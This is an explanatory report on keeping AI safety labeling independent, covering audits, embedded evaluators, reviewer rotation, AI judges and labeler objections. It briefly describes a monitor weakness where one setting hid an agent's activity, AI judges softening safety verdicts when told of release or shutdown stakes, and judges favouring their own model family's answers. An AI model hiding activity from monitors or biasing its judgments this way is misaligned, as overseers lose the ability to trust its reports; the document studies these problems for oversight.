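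Brundage and colleagues want further safeguards, including public registers of auditors' interests, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a limit on how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client. Lead auditors would own no shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any they own.

Other industries often limit a firm's revenue from any one client to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. The paper acknowledges that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. Labeling vendors would have the same problem, since a vendor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its revenue from each.

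For labeling, these rules suit people who write guidelines, set reference answers or settle disputes. A public register would show, for example, that a pharmacist who sets reference answers also advises the product team. A one-year cooling-off period would be harsh on a contractor earning $15 an hour, who usually has little influence over the labeling rules and can't afford to turn down the next job.

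### Reviewers inside the developer's offices

An evaluator who sees only finished labels will miss much of what shaped them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', usually at the developer's offices. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors, a flaw that would have been very hard to notice from outside.

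The paper focuses on how developers control and align the AI systems they use internally. In labeling, an embedded reviewer could see who asked for a guideline change and what evidence they gave, or compare a filter's threshold before and after a launch meeting. The reviewer could also examine users' conversations without the developer sending them anywhere.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues see this as an early sign of capture, because evaluators who work inside a company on its terms may come to ask only the questions that interest the company. They note existing tensions over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic later formed an evaluation partnership with Accenture. Accenture has also supplied Google with raters, so an auditor should ask whether any evaluator also supplies labelers.

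Charnock and colleagues accept that working close to a developer for a long time can threaten evaluators' independence. They suggest disclosure, cooling-off periods, and review of the findings by colleagues who don't work at the developer. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information from these reports, but not unwelcome conclusions. In practice, developers have had more control so far over what is published. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, the terms let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

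The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because embedding gives reviewers access while a central fund changes who pays them. A fund could therefore pay embedded reviewers. Those reviewers would be in a much stronger position if only the fund, and not the developer, could remove them. Under either arrangement, they could still become fond of the developer's staff.

### Two state laws

California and Illinois passed laws on outside AI evaluation in 2026. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organizations, which assess whether AI systems meet set criteria, but developers don't have to hire one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an organization earns the designation by showing a state agency its expertise, independence and documented methods.

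Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the audits begin in 2028, and auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers.

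The word "retain" suggests that the developer still hires the auditor, so even an auditor with no shares or side contracts would have an interest in being rehired the next year.

Neither paper describes any requirement in these laws about labelers or safety labels. SB 315 could cover some labels indirectly. If a developer's framework relied on a filter to stop people from making biological weapons, an auditor might reasonably ask who labeled the filter's training data. Labels on ordinary questions about medicine doses would probably fall outside a law aimed at catastrophic risks, even though blocking too many or too few of those questions can hurt people every day.

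### What outside review costs

Outside reviewers need to see real requests, which can include private details about people's health. Removing names is easy, but a pharmacist can't judge a child's dose without knowing the child's age and weight. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards such as company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on copies. These would let reviewers see the details on site.

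A developer can also use confidentiality to hide bad results. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. A back-check can show how much the withheld items could change the result. If the developer withholds 50 of the 400 sampled items and the pharmacists find 40 wrong labels among the other 350, the error rate in the full sample is between 10% (if all 50 withheld labels are right) and 22.5% (if all 50 are wrong).

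Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on AI safety evaluation at dedicated organizations. But checking labels on medicine or self-harm depends more on pharmacists and psychiatrists, who are far easier to find. They are also less likely to share social circles and assumptions with developers' staff, as many AI evaluators do according to Kalkar and colleagues. The developer will still need someone who can design the sample and interpret the results.

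Delays in settling disputed labels can favor one side. Suppose an outside panel takes ten days to settle a dispute, and the developer leaves the item out of the training data until then. A product team could then make the filter more permissive by disputing hundreds of inconvenient "block" labels just before a training run, even if it won none of the disputes. The developer should therefore count how many disputes seek to loosen the filter and how many seek to tighten it, and postpone the training run if the counts are lopsided. For live requests, someone without a launch target should decide, before any dispute arises, how to handle them while a dispute is pending.

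The outside reviewers have interests as well. Those who want another contract may go easy on whoever renews it. Others may exaggerate problems, because a back-checker who never finds anything looks like a waste of money. Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, which would remove one reason to find faults.

A developer can test for both biases by mixing harmless and dangerous reference items into the back-checkers' work. A back-checker who keeps marking the harmless items as violations may be trying to create more work for themselves, while one who passes the dangerous items may be trying to get their contract renewed. Carelessness or poor training could also explain either pattern, so the developer should ask back-checkers about their results before accusing them of bias.

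### How much control to hand over

The options in the table below range from a modest check to binding decisions by outsiders. Each option includes the safeguards of those above it.

| Level | What changes | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside back-check | Outsiders rejudge a random sample each month | Everything, including whether to act on the results |
| 2. Outside answers | Outsiders also write the reference answers and label the test set | Assignment, pay and dismissal |
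| 3. Separate budget | Staff outside the product team assign work at random, pay for it and decide dismissals | The size of the budget and who manages it |
| 4. Outside fund | A fund that the developer can't direct takes over those jobs | The guideline, the threshold and the final labels |
| 5. Binding decisions | An outside panel settles disputed items, and the developer must use its labels | The guideline and the threshold |

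Almost any developer can afford the first level, and its results help show whether the others are worthwhile. If the labels differ from the outsiders' in the same direction for two or three months in a row, the developer should move up to the next level. The second level costs little more, because outsiders can write the reference answers once and update them when the guideline changes.

The fourth level is the closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested, especially if it includes carefully designed pay for accuracy. The lower levels include only parts of that package, and nobody knows how much of the 80% reduction they would achieve. A separate budget is still a sensible step when a product manager decides whether to renew a vendor's contract. A full outside fund makes more sense when a labeling mistake could kill someone and the developer's income depends on the label.

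The experiment did not test binding decisions, which suit a small number of disputed items better than a whole queue. Even if the panel's decisions were binding, the developer could accept all its labels and still let a doubtful dose question through by raising the filter's threshold. The panel should therefore see each proposed change to the threshold or the guideline before it takes effect, and be free to publish an objection.

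## Rotating reviewers

Even reviewers whom the developer can't dismiss may grow fond of the people they work with. Rotation is meant to prevent this by moving reviewers between clients, teams or kinds of content on a fixed schedule. Regulators have required it of financial auditors for decades. The benefits have been modest and the drawbacks considerable, but some versions are worth copying.

### What rotation can fix

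Suppose a labeler has spent three years on a health chatbot with the same team lead. They like each other, so the labeler doesn't want to make trouble just before a launch. The labeler has also allowed hundreds of borderline dose questions and doesn't want to contradict those decisions. If the lead recommends people for next year's contract, the labeler has a third reason to go along with the lead.

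Someone new to the team has no friendships to protect or past decisions to defend. The hope of repeat work also matters less if everyone knows that the labeler will move on a set date. But the newcomer still works for the same vendor, follows the same guideline and loses points on the same reference items. If the correct answer to those items is usually "allow", the newcomer will soon learn to choose it too.

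Gujarat's pollution audits show how little rotation may achieve by itself. Duflo and colleagues found that false reports were common under the old system, even though audit firms had to leave a plant after three consecutive years. Plants still chose and paid their auditors, so a plant that lost one lenient firm could hire another. The three-year limit didn't solve the problem, though false reporting might have been worse without it.

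### Changing the partner or the whole firm

A company can change its auditor in two ways. The lead partner, the senior accountant who runs the audit, can hand over to a colleague at the same firm, or the company can hire a different firm. The nearest equivalents in labeling are changing the team lead and changing the vendor.

US rules make lead audit partners step down after five years and stay away for another five, but a company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The EU's 2014 rules limit both partners and firms. A firm can audit a listed company or similar client for at most 10 years, then must stay away for four (Chartered Accountants Ireland, *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*). Countries may extend the 10 years to 20 if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Lead partners must leave after at most seven years, a limit countries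 can shorten (Accountancy Europe, 2022), and wait three years before returning.

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential records from the US audit regulator to study partner changes at 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014. On average, audits got no worse as a partner approached the five-year limit, and they improved little when a new partner arrived. Companies did announce more corrections to their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests some new partners caught old mistakes.

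Every partner in the study faced the five-year limit, so its results can't show what would happen in a partner's tenth year. Five years may be too short for familiarity to do much harm. Audit firms also worked hard to make the changes go smoothly. Total hours rose after a new partner took over, and at larger clients the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one beforehand.

In a smaller study, Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes forced by the five-year rule. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they found no improvement after the changes and some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely in the new partner's first year or years. They urged caution because the sample was small and misstatements were rare.

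Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive. In Gipper and colleagues' data, new firms charged less and worked longer in their first year, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with their audits. Most of the audited companies had chosen to switch, however, and some may have done so because they were already in trouble.

### Compulsory firm rotation in Italy

Italy offers better evidence on compulsory changes because it has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since long before the EU rules. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that a new firm spent 17% more hours than normal on its first audit but charged 16% less. Later fee increases more than made up for the discount. The outgoing firm also charged 7% more than normal in its final year, though it didn't appear to work less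 carefully. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in a new auditor's first three years than in later years, so clients paid more without getting better audits.

An earlier paper found a similar pattern but explained it differently. Until 2006, Italian companies appointed auditors for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied audits from 1985 to 2004 and found that auditors became more cautious in the last three of the nine years, when their appointment could not be renewed again. They also report that 58% of the Italian regulator's suspensions of audit partners concerned auditors in their first three years with a client, compared with the third that would be expected if suspensions were spread evenly over nine years.

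Auditors in their last three years knew the client best and also had no renewal to lose, so the data can't easily separate these explanations. Caution also isn't the same as accuracy, since a cautious auditor recognizes losses early but a cautious labeler may block too much. Still, if hope of renewal affects judgment, a single long appointment is better than several short ones. Italy moved in this direction in 2006, when it removed the option to replace an auditor every three years. A developer could do the same by giving the pharmacists who recheck its labels a single non-renewable two-year term, with no way for the product team to dismiss them early.

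In 2006, Italy also began requiring partner changes every six years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) used this rule to compare the two kinds of rotation. Its measures of questionable adjustments to earnings were 26% to 36% lower after a partner change. Changing the firm brought no additional improvement, and investors seemed to trust reported earnings less after a firm change.

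Horton and colleagues offer another explanation for this result, which would weaken the case for changing team leads while keeping the vendor. Partners may have been more careful because they knew a rival firm would eventually take over and could expose their mistakes. If so, partner rotation would work less well without firm rotation, which might explain why it achieved so little in the US. Horton and colleagues couldn't test this because Italy never had partner rotation alone.

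### The US decision against firm rotation

In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, began considering whether to require companies to change audit firms periodically. Companies, their audit committees and accounting firms opposed the idea, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would have prohibited the board from requiring rotation. The bill's supporters argued that rotation would be expensive and disruptive, and that there were too few large audit firms to make it work. Critics replied that many companies had long, close relationships with the firms meant to hold them accountable.

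The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea anyway. In February 2014 its chair, James Doty, said it had no active project on term limits for auditors, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation*. The opponents included firms that stood to lose clients, but independent research didn't give the board much support either. ICAS, a professional body for accountants, reviewed the evidence and found that firm rotation might make auditors look more independent, but that the evidence was inconclusive on whether it affected their actual independence or audit quality.

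A developer should therefore be wary of replacing its labeling vendor every few years. A new vendor has to learn the guideline, may offer a low price and raise it later, and will probably draw the line between "block" and "allow" somewhat differently. A monthly outside back-check gives the developer some of the same benefit without retraining everyone, because the vendor's managers know outsiders will see their mistakes.

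### Inspectors who had visited before

Factory inspections offer larger samples and a simpler measure of familiarity. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one company that checks suppliers for major brands. Inspectors looked for violations such as child labor, unpaid wages and locked emergency exits.

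Teams reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of an average of 6.5, when at least one member had inspected the same factory before. Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory and accounted for factories' tendency to improve with each inspection. The company didn't assign inspectors at random, but it chose them mainly for their languages, availability and qualifications, so it probably wasn't sending familiar inspectors to better-run factories on purpose.

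The study can't show why returning inspectors reported less. They may have liked the factory managers, or looked only where they had found problems before. The managers may also have learned what a particular inspector checks. A new inspector would help in all three cases, and Short and colleagues recommend regular rotation.

Two other results suggest keeping expectations for rotation low. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the inspection, twice the difference associated with a returning inspector. Each extra course that the best-trained team member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two extra courses were associated with about as large a difference as a new inspector. Replacing a familiar inspector with a less trained one could cancel the benefit.

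The effect of familiarity may be even smaller for most labelers, because they never meet the users whose requests they judge. Team leads are closer to the inspectors' position because they deal with the client regularly.

### A schedule for 30 labelers

Suppose a vendor has three product lines (a health assistant, a homework helper for teenagers and a general chatbot), each with ten labelers and a team lead. Moving all three teams on the same day every ten months would be simplest, but it would leave every line without anyone who knew its guideline well. The team leads might also move with their labelers and keep the old loyalties.

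It is better to move one labeler from each line every month, from health to homework, homework to general, and general to health. Everyone then spends ten months on a line and returns to it after 20 months away. The EU's audit rules similarly require firms to rotate senior staff in phases, individually rather than as a whole team. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of Gipper, Hail and Leuz's paper, also found that changes seemed more disruptive when several members of an audit team started together.

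The vendor should draw lots for the order of the first moves and publish the dates. Otherwise a team lead could use rotation to get rid of someone who blocks too many requests. Arthur Andersen removed one of its partners, Carl Bass, from its work for Enron, and Gipper and colleagues cite this as an example of how a partner may be removed after challenging a client's accounting. Moving someone early can also be justified. In their data, companies more often had to correct their accounts in the year before an unexplained early change of partner, which suggests that some audit firms were replacing partners who had done poor work. Anyone who wants to move a labeler early should therefore have to give a written reason to someone outside the product team.

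In their first week on a line, newcomers study the guideline and then judge 100 doubtful items that the line labeled the month before, without seeing the earlier labels. At four minutes an item, the judging takes just under seven hours. They then go through the differences with an experienced colleague. If they shadowed the colleague first, they would pick up the line's habits before anyone could learn from their fresh view.

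Suppose the health line blocked 38% of these items, while the year's 12 newcomers blocked 45% on average. The line may have grown lenient, or the newcomers may not know enough about medicines. Outside pharmacists can judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. If the pharmacists mostly agree with the newcomers, the line needs recalibrating, and if they mostly agree with the line, the newcomers need more training.

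When labelers on one line disagree, the vendor's software sends the item to a randomly chosen person on another line who used to work on the first. That person knows the guideline but no longer answers to the first line's team lead. Because the choice is random, nobody can arrange for a sympathetic colleague to get the item. If each line produces 25 disputes a day, settling all 75 at four minutes each takes ten minutes a day per labeler. During the first year, when few people have worked on more than one line, outside experts will have to settle more of the disputes.

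Team leads need their own schedule, and having a fourth lead makes it possible to change one at a time. Each lead runs a line for nine months, then trains newcomers for three months before taking over another line. In the table, A to D stand for the four leads.

| Months | Health | Homework | General | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | B | C | D |
| 4–6 | D | B | C | A |
| 7–9 | D | B | A | C |
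| 10–12 | D | C | A | B |
| 13–15 | B | C | A | D |

The leads rotate from health to general to homework, the opposite direction from the labelers, so a lead doesn't stay with a favorite labeler. The product managers don't rotate, but each gets a new lead every nine months.

### What the schedule costs

Each labeler's move uses up about 89 working hours. The newcomer spends a 40-hour week in training, and colleagues spend about eight hours helping. Suppose the newcomer then needs 17% more time per item for seven weeks, the same percentage increase in hours that new audit firms needed in Italy. That adds another 41 hours (7 × (40 − 40/1.17)).

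With 36 moves a year, the total is about 3,200 hours, or just over 5% of the 60,000 hours that 30 full-time labelers work. At $15 an hour, that is $48,000. The fourth team lead costs another $50,000 at $25 an hour, unless the vendor already employs a trainer. Together, the two come to about 11% of the labelers' wages. The 17% is a placeholder, which the vendor should replace with its own figure after the first few moves.

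Newcomers also make more mistakes. Suppose experienced labelers get 10% of doubtful items wrong and newcomers get 16% wrong for their first two months. Over a ten-month stay, the average is 11.2% whether people move one at a time or all together. Staggering the moves therefore prevents few individual errors, but it stops them from concentrating on the same items.

If three labelers vote on each item and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of doubtful items when all three are experienced and on 6.9% when all three are new. Moving everyone at once would therefore mean two months at 6.9%. With staggered moves, about two of the ten labelers on a line are new at any time, and the error rate stays at about 3.5% all year if the software never assigns two newcomers to the same item.

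Rotating labelers reduces familiarity but also some accuracy, and the vendor can test whether it is worthwhile. It could randomly choose half the labelers to rotate for a year while the others stay in place, then have outsiders recheck both groups' labels. If the labelers who stayed don't lean further toward the client's preferred answer than those who rotated, the vendor can lengthen the ten months or stop rotating. But a test with 30 people would miss a small effect.

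A developer that can't afford the whole schedule should start with the team leads. They have the most contact with the client, there are fewer of them to retrain, and the Italian results on partners offer some support for rotating them.

### Sharing out disturbing work

The same schedule can limit how long anyone works with distressing material. If most suicide-related items come from the health line, each labeler would work on them for 10 months and have 20 months away. The 10 months fit the limit of six months to a year that Tahlia Kirk suggested for sensitive roles.

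However, rotation exposes 30 people to this material instead of ten, without reducing the total amount. Labelers who don't want to work on the health line should be able to alternate between the other two lines at the same pay. Those who do work on it still need daily limits and breaks, since ten months is a long time to wait for relief. If they show signs of distress, the vendor should move them immediately instead of waiting for their scheduled date.

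### When to leave people in place

Rotation is a poor choice when very few people can do the work. Suppose a developer has only two toxicologists who can tell a nurse's question about an antidote from a poisoner's search for a drug that has no antidote. Moving one to homework questions would halve that expertise, and the replacement might make worse mistakes than any caused by familiarity. The developer can instead leave both in place, change the team lead they report to, and keep launch plans from them. An outside toxicologist can recheck a sample of their labels each month.

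Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies present a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, partly because evaluators who already know a company's systems can investigate an incident faster. Of the first two assessments, one lasted three weeks and the other six days, which left little time for loyalty to develop. A permanent presence would allow more. Two evaluators could serve overlapping two-year terms, with one leaving each year. The company would always have someone who knew its systems, and neither evaluator could hope for a renewal.

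Short projects don't suit rotation either. A labeler who moved halfway through a three-month contract would spend most of the remaining time learning the new work. A vendor that loses half its labelers every year already has plenty of new ones. The people who have stayed too long there are probably the team leads and guideline writers.

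## When an AI model does the labeling

A developer can avoid rotation schedules, pay schemes and breaks by giving the labeling to an AI model, which researchers call an AI judge. An AI judge isn't paid, has no quota and doesn't tire. It also has no friends on the product team and no contract up for renewal. When the guideline changes, it can relabel a year of old items within a day, so the developer can compare the old and new versions every time.

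AI judges can also change their verdicts when the same answers appear in a different order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order and asked again. The verdict changed in 55.4% of cases. These were older models, and a developer can reduce the problem by running every pair both ways. The conflict of interest is harder to remove because people still control what the judge does.

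### Where the interest goes

When an AI judge does the labeling, a few people make the decisions that once depended on hundreds of labelers. Each decision below could change the label on the question "How much paracetamol is too much?"

| Decision | How it could favor "allow" | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Exempt "general dosing information" | Who drafted the wording, who approved it and why |
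| Picking the model | Try six models and keep the one that blocks least | Results for every model tried |
| Setting the threshold | Raise the score needed for a block from 1% to 10% | A dated record of each threshold and the reason for it |
| Choosing which cases people see | Send reviewers only the blocked questions, so they can overturn a "block" but never an "allow" | The selection rule, and how many items of each label reviewers saw |

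A judge's written policy needs the same tests as any other guideline change. The choice of model deserves as much attention, because reasonable choices can give very different results. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), 18 models labeled texts for 37 social science tasks, including hate speech, with at least five versions of the instructions for each task. The researchers tested whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. When human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a significant difference 94.4% of the time. When human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it 98.1% of the time.

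Anyone who can try 90 combinations will sometimes find one that gives a convenient result by luck, and newer models may vary less. But even when no one deliberately picked a convenient result, the best models in the study led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time.

Suppose a product manager with a launch target tries six models with five prompt wordings each on 1,000 borderline health questions, and the share blocked ranges from 22% to 41%. All 30 setups look reasonable, so the manager can choose the one that blocks 22% without asking anyone for a false label. To prevent this, someone with no launch target should choose the setup by its accuracy on a test set that outsiders labeled. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering such choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.

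### One sentence in the instructions

A developer who copies contractor guidelines into a model's instructions may also copy a promise of a bonus or a warning about dismissal. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that such sentences can matter, even though a model can't use the money.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name. In one, someone named Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation from the text alone, so the only valid answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, but never when the same text used a made-up name.

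The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions. Before the change, the rate of unsupported labels, measured as the gap between famous and made-up names, was 17.0%. It rose to 29.3% with a promise of a bonus for every specific answer, to 25.7% with a warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed, and to 20.0% with an instruction to work fast. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or below 0.1% throughout.

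These labels were occupations, and the closest equivalent in safety work is probably a category such as "Needs Caution", which a judge might use less often if its instructions rewarded firm answers. An ordinary accuracy check might not reveal the problem. Under the standard instructions, 98.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so anyone who checked them against an encyclopedia would have approved nearly all of them. Reminding the model that the person was not the celebrity, or replacing the name with a placeholder, eliminated the unsupported labels.

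In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on safety verdicts. Three open models marked answers "safe" or "unsafe", with or without a sentence saying that the scores could lead to the evaluated model being retrained, shut down or released to millions of users. The sentence about release caused the largest shift, lowering the share of borderline answers that a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3% on one set of prompts. On a second set, the same sentence raised that model's share of unsafe verdicts by 2.4 percentage points.

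The paper reports an average shift toward "safe" of about 3 points, but its detailed results work out to less, about 2.7 points on the first set of prompts and 0.5 on the second. The effect is small and uneven, but it would be hard to notice. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments.

Developers should keep launch dates and commercial stakes out of the instructions they give an AI judge, just as they should with human labelers. An auditor can test a suspicious sentence in the instructions by having the judge label the same 1,000 doubtful items with and without it, then counting how many labels change in each direction.

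### Judging the developer's own products

A developer that uses its own model to judge its chatbot gains from a lenient verdict. The judge might also miss faults that the two models share. Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue in *aipsy-judge* that "a safety grader that shares a vendor's post-training shares its blind spots." Post-training is the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behavior.

In one paper, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 3,000 chatbot replies in mental health, companionship and coaching conversations. The replies came from models by the same three developers. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini scored Google's replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT and Claude each scored their own developer's replies about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, so the paper reports favoritism only in Gemini.

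That comparison mixes favoritism with how strictly each judge scores overall. The paper's averages imply that Gemini also scored other developers' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, so only about 0.43 of its 0.99 points was specific to Google. Claude scored other developers' replies about 0.89 points lower than the other judges did, but Anthropic's only 0.12 points lower, which also looks like favoritism.

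The evidence on blind spots partly undercuts the paper's claim. All three judges tended to give high empathy scores to warm but hollow replies that a psychologist scored 1 or 2, so switching from one of these judges to another would not have fixed the problem.

Keeman and Keeman are also arguing for their own tool, a judge they trained on a weighted blend of the three models' scores. They acknowledge that it beats the individual models "by construction", because they measured it against that blend. They also acknowledge that it inherits the problem with empathy. Their only human benchmark was one psychologist from their own lab, who had helped design the test.

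*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides stronger evidence, because a computer program could determine the right verdict for some tasks. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether answers met written criteria, a format close to a safety label. On coding tests, most models were more likely to pass a failing answer if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing answer if it was its own, but such mistakes were rare because 97% of its verdicts were correct.

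The same study used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by people. GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own. The study took the right verdicts from a vote among five models, so they are less certain than in the coding tests. Judges favored themselves more on criteria that penalize a fault and on those about emergency referrals. The bias on fault criteria matters for safety labels because most safety rules describe faults.

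A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues controlled for this by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support in head-to-head comparisons, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for rivals would have suggested a bias of 16 points, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest. All four families got a lift from their own judge, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

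Familiarity may explain part of the same-family bias. The judges tended to favor text they would have been more likely to produce themselves, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. The size of the bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not, so a developer has to test the particular judge it plans to use.

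### People who check the model's labels

Many developers have people review the model's labels, which might guard against these problems. *Bias in the Loop* tested how well such reviewers work. Its 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly from an AI, and decided whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

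They randomly varied three things. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. For some, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect. The bonus was a weak incentive, since someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning it could expect only 7.5 pence. Having to supply the right figure made people accept more wrong suggestions but reject fewer correct ones. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and that difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

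The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions. Safety labeling consists largely of applying definitions, so reviewers may be worst at catching the mistakes that matter most. People who viewed AI favorably also missed more errors than skeptics did, which is a reason not to recruit reviewers only from an AI company's staff.

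Pay per item, which the experiment did not test, could make the problem worse, because reviewers would earn the most by approving every label at a glance. If the model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 95% of the time, enough to meet the target that Facebook once set its contractors. The developer's records will show that a person confirmed every label, even if nobody read the items. If the developer trains the next model on those labels, it will probably repeat the first model's mistakes.

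Paying reviewers by the hour removes the reward for speed, and planting errors among the suggested labels shows whether reviewers are checking them. These errors should include misapplied rules as well as obvious slips. *Bias in the Loop* also suggests having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the person who rejects it.

The developer can measure how much the model's suggestion influences reviewers by hiding it on a random tenth of items. If reviewers block 10% of the doubtful questions that the model marked "allow" when they can see its label, but 18% of similar questions when they can't, the suggestion is probably changing their judgment. *Bias in the Loop* had no group that worked without suggestions, so it couldn't measure this.

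### Choosing a judge, a policy and a sample

A developer should start with a judge from another company, or several from different companies. If the judge is an open model, the developer can run it on its own computers and avoid sending users' health questions to a rival. Using several judges reduces favoritism, but Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five developers did not remove it.

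Averaging the judges' scores can also hide a warning. In one conversation that Keeman and Keeman describe, a user had the means of self-harm in hand, and the chatbot offered comfort but no emergency resources. Gemini gave it full marks for handling the crisis, and the average of the three judges was above 3 out of 5. It would be safer to have a person review an item whenever any judge sees danger. The three judges disagreed about whether a crisis was present in only 6.8% of replies, so people could review all those disagreements.

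Outsiders with no stake in the launch should write the policy, but the AI judge may not follow it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found them generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one their training favored. The policy's writers can check for this by preparing a second version that should reverse the label on 100 items. If only 40 labels change, the judge is largely not following the policy, and better wording may not help.

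People should check a random sample of the AI judge's labels, including some it gave with high confidence. Many teams have people review only the low-confidence labels. Suppose a judge labels 9,000 items with high confidence and gets 4% of them wrong, and labels another 1,000 with low confidence and gets 30% wrong. People who review only the low-confidence labels can fix 300 errors, but they will never see the other 360, so they won't notice if those errors mostly favor "allow".

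A random sample of 400 confident items would turn up about 16 of these errors, enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 2% to 6%. Because violations are rare, the developer should sample the judge's "block" and "allow" labels separately. It should also check more items on subjects where judges are weak. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Questions about medicine doses are probably closer to the second group.

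The back-checkers should not see the judge's label or its confidence score. Someone outside the product team should draw the sample, because a manager could otherwise leave out the subjects on which the judge is most lenient.

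## Letting labelers skip, object and report

Back-checks take weeks to reveal a bad rule, but a labeler may spot one on the first morning. Suppose a new guideline tells labelers to judge only the user's latest message. A user writes that nobody would miss them, then asks in the next message, "How much paracetamol is too much?" The labeler has to mark the question "allow" despite seeing the danger. The developer would want to hear about the problem that day, but labelers often have good reasons to keep quiet.

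### Why labelers keep quiet

Labelers with an objection may not know whom to tell. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, or for its competitors. Outlier gives its clients and projects code names such as "Cabbage Patch" and makes workers sign confidentiality agreements. One language specialist said workers were strictly forbidden even to discuss who they suspected the client was.

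Labelers also have little protection if they complain. A worker in India earned about $20 to $30 on Outlier, then the company emailed to say it had suspended the account for a breach of policy. The worker asked about it, got no proper answer and was never paid. Outlier doesn't promise future work in its terms, so it could also drop someone by sending no more tasks. That person would have trouble telling this from the long gaps between tasks that many people on the platform described.

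Hiding the client's name can still be good practice, because labelers can object without knowing it if they have an address that somebody reads. A person outside the vendor could run that address and pass messages on under the project's code name.

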